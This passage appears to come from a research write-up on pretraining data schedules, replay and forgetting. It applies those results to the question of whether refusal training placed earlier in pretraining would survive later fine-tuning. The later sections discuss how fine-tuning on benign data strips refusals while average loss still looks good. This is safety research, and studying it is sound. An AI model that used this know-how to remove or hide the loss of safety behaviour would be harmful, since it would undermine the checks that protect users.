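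Small datasets are an exception to the paper's advice to use specialist data "as early in training as possible". With 30 million tokens of music, adding a 1% share only during the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than including the music from the start. It worked better even than a 0.1% share from the start, which gives the same 200 million tokens of music, or about seven passes through the dataset. The length of the final fine-tuning stage could still vary. With 3 million tokens, even late introduction caused too much overfitting.

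Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, also fixed the total amount of training on target data, using 4 million target tokens in a run of 4 billion. They varied how much of the target data they saved for the second stage and how much general data they mixed into that stage (replay). The table shows the improvement over a baseline that saves all the target data for the second stage and uses no replay. A value of 2 means the baseline would need twice as much target data to reach the same loss.

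| Target data | Replay only | Best schedule, with early target data allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Mathematics | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Instructions | 2.06 | 4.80 |

Early data improved the immediate loss for mathematics and instructions in Kotha and Liang's experiments, but worsened it in Feng and colleagues' fixed-total comparison. The results probably differ because Kotha and Liang repeated their small dataset many times, so concentrating it at the end led to overfitting, while Feng and colleagues used each token once.

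A larger share of target data cannot always make up for a late start. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) added code at different points in a 128-billion-token pretraining run and then fine-tuned the models on Python. Models given 10% code from 42 billion tokens onward did better than models given 30% code from 84 billion onward, even though the later group saw more code in total (about 13 billion tokens, compared with about 8.6 billion). Liu and colleagues suggest that models become less able to adapt as pretraining continues. The learning rate also falls during pretraining, which could explain part of the difference.

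They also derive a limit on how much later training can raise the loss on earlier data:

$$\Delta L_{\text{early}} \le -\eta\sum_k g_{\text{early}}^{(k)}\cdot g_{\text{later}}^{(k)} + \eta\,M\,\big(L_{\text{later}}(\theta_0)-L_{\text{later}}^*\big).$$

$\eta$ is the step size, $k$ counts the steps, $M$ bounds the curvature of the early loss and $\theta_0$ are the weights before later training. The sum measures whether the two gradients agree, and the last term measures how much the model still has to learn about the later task. If the formula predicts safety erosion well, a developer could reduce it by moving refusals earlier and also by including examples of users' likely tasks in the original training, though none of these experiments tested that.

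### Whether refusals would behave the same way

Average loss is a poor measure of whether a model still refuses. Suppose fine-tuning reduces the probability of the first token of a refusal from 99% to 1% and leaves the probabilities of the other 99 tokens unchanged. The loss on the first token rises by 4.6, but the average over the answer rises by only 0.046. The model would almost never refuse, yet its retained loss would look nearly perfect. A low retained loss on the Tulu 3 mixture is therefore weak evidence about ASR.

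The theory also assumes that later tasks don't use the specialized features, which is plausible for a model that learns music and then chemistry. But everyday instruction data conflicts directly with refusing, so the decision to refuse looks more like what the theory calls a conflicting feature. Recognizing a harmful request could be a specialized feature, since benign data contains no such requests. This would fit Guo and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models still represented harmful requests internally but no longer refused them. Early exposure might then mainly protect recognition, which already survives fine-tuning.

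Feng acknowledges that the experiments used distinct domains and that the benefit could change when the target data and later data are closely related or in conflict. Of the targets tested, instruction data is the closest to refusals, and it produced the one clear exception among the larger models.

Safety datasets are also much smaller than the datasets in most of these experiments. At 100 tokens each, the 7,774 safety examples Hsiung and colleagues used would total about 0.8 million tokens. One pass through them would make up 0.008% of a 10-billion-token pretraining run, about a ninth of the smallest non-zero share Feng and colleagues tested. Making them 0.1% of a 200-billion-token run would take about 250 passes, and Baek and colleagues found that far fewer passes caused overfitting on their small datasets. A developer moving refusals into pretraining would therefore probably have to generate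 many more, as Maini and colleagues did, or add them only near the end of pretraining.
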